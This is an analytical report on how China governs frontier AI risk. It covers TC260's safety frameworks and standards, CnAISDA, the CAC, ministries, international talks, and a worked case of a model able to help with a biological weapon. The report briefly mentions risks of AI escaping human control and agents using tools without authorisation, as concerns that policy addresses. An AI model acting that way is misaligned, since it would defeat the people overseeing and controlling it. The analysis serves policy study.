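Framework 1.0 had four principles of governance, and Framework 3.0 has a fifth, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. Under it, TC260 calls for laws and regulations, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, so that AI always remains under human control. Xi had listed the same measures in the same order, with the same aim, in his speech to the World AI Conference two months earlier. In the preface, TC260 also writes of finding the right answers to four "questions of the times" about AI, probably an allusion to the four observations in Xi's speech. TC260 names the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Xi had celebrated in the speech, as a platform for cooperation.

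This overlap suggests that the drafters stay close to the leadership's language. This is useful to them because officials who want to work on loss of control can now cite Xi's own words.

TC260 had described AI seizing control nearly two years before Xi's speech, so the borrowed sentence does not show that the speech produced the Framework's technical content. The demand for human control is even older. Official phrases circulate in China for years, and the speech and the Framework may both have drawn on existing language. The borrowed sentence also does not show how much priority an agency will give the subject, because citing the leadership is a safe way to introduce almost any policy.

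### From framework to standards

The Framework would matter more if TC260 turned its passages on catastrophic risk into standards. TC260's plan for doing so is a draft standards system from January 2025, which lists 24 current and future standards for carrying out Framework 1.0. According to Concordia AI, the draft includes existing work on misuse of AI for cyberattacks and plans for new standards on loss of control, alignment, risk assessment and agents. A proposed guide to building AI safety guardrails would address loss of control, but it was unclear whether anyone was writing it. Concordia AI's summary does not mention a standard on CBRN weapons.

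Sheehan and Singer report that ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for categorising and grading AI risks. Grading was still among the committee's priorities in April 2026. That spring, Concordia AI noted that TC260 had not yet updated the standards system to match Framework 2.0.

Its other recent documents deal mainly with more immediate problems. A guide from September 2025 explains how to classify and respond to AI security incidents, but does not explicitly address frontier risks, according to Concordia AI. A 90-page report on agents identifies 11 threats, mostly operational, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the report's proposals to limit agents' autonomy and let people intervene reflect some concern about human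 control.

No TC260 standard known to be in force by late 2026 requires developers to test models for loss-of-control risks or for the ability to help with CBRN weapons. The committee removed a passage on long-term risks from its generative AI standard before the standard took effect. When version 3.0 of the framework was released, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the CAC, told CCTV that China still urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails. If these more basic tests are not yet routine, compulsory tests for catastrophic risks will probably not come soon.

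GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, a commentary from a Geneva security institute, describes a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI that requires tests for extreme risks before release, and adds that TC260's standards "point in the same direction". That is a fair description of the committee's plans, but not yet of its standards.

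The labelling standard took effect less than nine months after the draft plan, so slow bureaucracy alone doesn't explain the delay. Labels are easy to specify and check, but it is much harder to measure whether a model would give real help to someone making a weapon. Sheehan and Singer describe the science of AI evaluation as immature in China and elsewhere. TC260 may also have put labelling first because labelling serves the government's long-standing interest in controlling content.

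### Who is the Framework for?

Sheehan and Singer argue that the Framework is written mainly for a domestic audience. If they are right, it is better read as a guide to future Chinese rules than as diplomacy. Their main evidence is that Framework 1.0 led to domestic standards. They also point to the launch of 2.0 at the CAC's Cybersecurity Week, a thoroughly domestic event. China presented a different AI initiative at the UN General Assembly the following week.

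The launch of Framework 3.0 fits their account, since it took place at the opening of the 2026 Cybersecurity Week in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Much of the frameworks' content fits it too. Framework 1.0, for example, tells staff in Chinese government departments to use strong passwords and back up their data, which is advice for a domestic audience rather than for diplomats.

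Some evidence points the other way, and Sheehan and Singer give part of it themselves. TC260 wrote the first version to implement a diplomatic initiative, publishes each version with an official English translation, and calls for countries to share information about threats. State media also present the framework to foreigners as a Chinese contribution, as *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) did for version 2.0. Sheehan and Singer respond that China is leading by example, not preparing for any particular international agreement.

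They are probably right about the Framework as a whole. Their case is weaker for the passages on catastrophic risk, because the standards that came out of the first version covered labelling. The warnings about weapons have been in the text since 2024, but no known standard has followed from them, so for now they serve more to inform readers, including foreign ones, than to guide Chinese developers. The domestic reading fits loss of control better, since TC260 is now drafting the mandatory standard for agents.

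## Which body does China treat as responsible for frontier AI risk?

No known Chinese law or official draft puts one body in charge of frontier AI risk. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) comes closest, because it regulates AI services and steers TC260. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) represents China in dealings with foreign AI safety institutes, but it has no power over Chinese developers. Several ministries handle other parts of the work.

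| Body | Legal authority over developers | Official mandate on frontier risk | Ability to test models | Role abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | None | None published | None of its own, but several members test models | Counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes |
| CAC, with TC260 | Regulates AI services | General mandate for AI; guides the Frameworks | Relies largely on companies' own assessments | Organises the World Internet Conference |
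| Industry ministry | Regulates the industry and oversees industry standards | None known | Has research institutes that test models | Its think tanks belong to CnAISDA |
| Ministry of State Security | Investigates threats to state security | None known | Not public | Little that is public |
| Economic planning agency | Coordinates economic policy | None known; has announced work on an AI law | None known | Took part in talks with the UK |
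| Foreign Ministry | None | Leads talks with other governments | None known | China's main negotiator |

### CnAISDA

CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025 alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. It was listed among the summit's side events as "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute", according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that work to reduce AI risks, often by testing models. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. When ten members formed an international network of institutes a year later, China was not among them. DigiChina suggests this was partly because China had no institute.

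CnAISDA has eight founding members:

- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, all state-backed laboratories;
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the China Center for Information Industry Development, two think tanks under the industry ministry.

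Tsinghua is the hub of CnAISDA, which uses the university's address and phone number. CnAISDA's members do not include two institutions with similar aims that the Beijing and Shanghai local governments set up in 2024.

The Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts safety before development and calls the network an association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) suggests that the order may be meant to stress safety to foreigners and development at home. "Network" is the more accurate word, because the members keep their separate identities and functions.

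The English and Chinese texts of the document that CnAISDA presented in Paris differ in a similar way. The English text calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese text calls for early warning about such systems but does not mention thresholds. Setting thresholds would require somebody to decide what level of risk is unacceptable. Both texts say that the world should be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. This is more direct than anything in the Initiative or the Action Plan, but CnAISDA has no means of curbing those models itself.

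Singer and colleagues trace CnAISDA to a small group of scientists and former officials rather than a ministry. Its best-known figures are Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist; Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council; and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Yao told the 2024 World AI Conference that humanity would be "eliminated" if it did nothing about AI. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, several Chinese experts spoke in favour of a national institute, and the Third Plenum decision a month later encouraged some of them. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then appeared to compete for the role. Setting up CnAISDA as a network let the government include most of these groups without choosing between them.

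According to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025), CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff, budget of its own or Chinese-language website in October 2025. Britain's institute launched with £50 million a year and has had more than 100 staff. Fu had said that CnAISDA had government support, and an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, later confirmed this publicly.

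CnAISDA's main activity in its first months was at the World AI Conference in July 2025, where it held panels on subjects such as the risks of AI agents and ways to verify international agreements. Elmgren and colleagues mention no tests by CnAISDA itself, but two of its members, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with an evaluation of Chinese and foreign models that used the British institute's software.

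This record supports the view that CnAISDA is mainly a diplomatic front. The newsletter Geopolitechs, whose author attended side events in Paris, describes it as a loose network without a secretariat that will probably talk mostly to foreign institutes. Singer and colleagues also think the government backed it mainly to gain a role in global discussions. Its website has no Chinese version, which a body meant to supervise Chinese companies would presumably have.

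The CnAISDA network could still grow into a working institute. Its members already employ people who test models, so the government would need to add only money and a mandate. Some of its leading figures also hold posts closer to regulation. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, appears on CnAISDA's website and chairs TC260's working group on AI. But Zhou can bring test methods into Chinese standards without CnAISDA, so the government has less reason to build it up.

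Singer and colleagues suggested that an early test of CnAISDA's domestic influence would be whether the July 2025 conference produced concrete commitments on frontier safety. The Action Plan published there called for testing in general terms and did not say who should do it. By that measure, CnAISDA had little influence on policy in its first months, although its members may have had more.

### The CAC and TC260

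The CAC has legal powers that CnAISDA lacks. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, was quick to interpret the Third Plenum decision, in an interview with Xinhua on 12 August 2024. According to Concordia AI's summary, he promised stronger Chinese models and computing power, guidance on using AI in different sectors, and safety standards. He wanted to prevent leaks of personal information, fabricated information and violations of intellectual property, which would extend the CAC's existing work on data and online content. In the points that Concordia AI reports, Zhuang did not claim responsibility for catastrophic risk.

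The CAC has since come closer to addressing frontier AI risk directly. An expert commentary on its website about Framework 2.0 explains the principle of preventing loss of control as a guard against threats to human survival, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In September 2026, a headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* said that "China's AI regulator" had flagged loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology. The headline probably refers to the CAC, which *AI Safety in China #24* calls the country's lead AI regulator.

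The CAC is the lead regulator of AI in general, but that does not by itself give it a duty to find dangerous models. Most of its rules apply to services that people use. China's rules on humanlike AI services show how such a duty could work. According to a University of Cologne blog on AI regulation, a provider must do a security assessment when it launches a service, makes a major technical change, or reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. A regulator could also require an assessment when a model has a dangerous capability, but no known Chinese rule does so.

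### The industry ministry

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology can draw on more testing expertise. In July 2026 one of its research centres invited companies and experts to help build a safety benchmark for AI models, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The benchmark will cover 31 risks and measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Biological weapons and loss of control are not among these six categories, although either could be among the 31 risks.

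The ministry's work overlaps with TC260's. In December 2024 the ministry set up its own AI standards committee, with a working group on safety and governance. A draft plan from that committee covers risk classification and agent safety, both of which TC260 also works on. Concordia AI notes that the ministry's committee writes industry standards, which rank below TC260's national ones. The research centre justified its new benchmark by saying that current frameworks do not meet the needs of safety governance. This suggests that the ministry does not regard TC260's work as sufficient.

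The ministry also has influence over an industry body, the AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with CAICT. In December 2024 seventeen companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They promised to:

- appoint a leader and a team responsible for AI safety;
- have experts attack their models before release to find weaknesses;
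- protect training data and users' data;
- secure their infrastructure and prepare for incidents;
- disclose their models' limits and their safety measures;
- study frontier risks, including "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots.

The companies did not promise to test for help with weapons, to report dangerous results to the government or to hold back a model that crosses a set threshold. CAICT then asked them to provide details of their safety teams and tests by March 2025.

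CnAISDA restated the commitments in July 2025 with slightly more emphasis on frontier risk. Elmgren and colleagues noted that DeepSeek was missing from this "second round". A reader disputes this in a comment below their article, saying that the new text was only a work plan that companies had not yet been asked to sign, and that DeepSeek and others had just reported on how they carried out the original commitments. If the reader is right, DeepSeek's absence is not a sign of weaker commitment.

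### Security, planning and emergencies

The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has given some of the most prominent warnings about AI by any Chinese official, but his ministry has no known role in approving models. In his September 2026 essay, he called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The Third Plenum had called for a supervision system more than two years earlier. The urgency of Chen's call suggests he did not think the CAC had already built one.

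The NDRC has taken a larger role in planning the law. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its department for innovation and high technology, said China would speed up "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation. He also promised laws on data, computing power and algorithms, along with safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reports the speech, does not mention a lead agency or a date for a draft. It adds that the justice minister, He Rong, had promised in the spring to speed up research on AI legislation. Both officials represent departments other than the CAC.

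The state could also deal with an AI catastrophe through emergency planning. China released a revised national emergency plan in February 2025. Three days later, the Politburo held a study session that placed AI under public security, where Xi called for prevention before harm occurs. Concordia AI describes both events but does not say which agency should watch for AI emergencies. An emergency plan is better suited to organising a response than to deciding whether a laboratory may release a model.

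### Who speaks for China abroad?

Diplomats rather than regulators have led China's official talks on AI. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* recounts that Foreign Ministry officials headed the Chinese side at the first government talks on AI with the United States, held in Geneva in 2024. According to Concordia AI, the head of the ministry's arms control department, Sun Xiaobo, led the Chinese delegation at the first talks with Britain in May 2025, which included officials from the National Development and Reform Commission.

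Negotiators need a domestic body to carry out what they agree. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that unless agencies can test models, define thresholds and authorise action, a deal between leaders creates "a channel rather than a process". CnAISDA could advise on tests but could not require a Chinese company to undergo one.

Premier Li Qiang announced China's support for a separate project, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2025, and China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reported the signing a year later. Xi called the organization's creation "a major move by China", according to a Chinese Foreign Ministry readout. Elmgren and colleagues see the organization as part of an effort increasingly centred on spreading AI to other countries. It gives China a forum of its own, but there is no sign that it will inspect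 Chinese laboratories.

### A worked case: a model that helps with a biological weapon

Suppose a Chinese laboratory is about to release a model, and its own testers find that the model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon.

If the laboratory signed the industry commitments, its testers should have a safety team and a responsible leader to report to. No known AI rule requires the laboratory to tell the CAC, the industry ministry or the Ministry of State Security. China's general laws on biosecurity and security incidents might require it to, but it is unclear whether they cover a model that has not yet harmed anyone.

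A laboratory could stop the release of its own model. In 2026, for example, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) delayed publishing the weights of its model GLM-5.3 because of the risk of cyberattacks, according to the article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A company under more commercial pressure might decide differently.

If the laboratory plans to offer the model to the Chinese public as a service, the 2023 interim rules on generative AI give the CAC some power. The laboratory must assess the service's safety and register it, and the authorities could refuse. But TC260 removed biological weapons from the standard that guides these assessments, so a laboratory could follow the standard without mentioning what its testers found. Ethics reviewers might catch the problem earlier. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology news, lists a draft regulation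 that would require ethics reviews for AI that could endanger people. The final rules would determine whether reviewers could block a release.

The gap is wider if the laboratory publishes the model's weights for anyone to download. The duty to register falls on service providers, and publishing weights may not count as providing a service. China introduced new AI export controls in October 2026, but Concordia AI described them in a headline as "not the end of open weight". No known rule requires a developer to test whether a model could help with biological weapons before publishing its weights.

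In practice, the Chinese state could probably stop any release it knew about. It showed how forcefully it can act against an AI company's plans in April 2026, when it ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a developer of AI agents. But the officials with the power to intervene may not learn that a model is dangerous until it is public.

### Is responsibility spread on purpose, or unsettled?

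Many Chinese experts believe that China already has a fairly complete system for governing AI, with several agencies covering different sectors and parts of the industry, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. On this view, China has divided responsibility deliberately. Doing so makes sense because biological weapons, hacking and faulty agents call for different expertise, and a single agency could miss dangers outside its own field. CnAISDA's design also shows that the government sometimes prefers forming a coalition to choosing a single institution.

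The other view is that China has not yet decided which body is responsible. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* says the leadership has raised AI safety but officials "haven't made up their mind" about it. The overlapping standards committees and Chen Yixin's call for a new system fit this view.

China seems to have divided the ordinary work on purpose. The CAC handles online services, the industry ministry supports testing and the Foreign Ministry negotiates. But the evidence suggests that responsibility for catastrophic risk is unsettled. Even a deliberate division would need a rule about who must be told first when a laboratory finds a dangerous capability, and who decides what to do. The comprehensive AI law would be an obvious place for that rule, if its drafters choose to include frontier risk.
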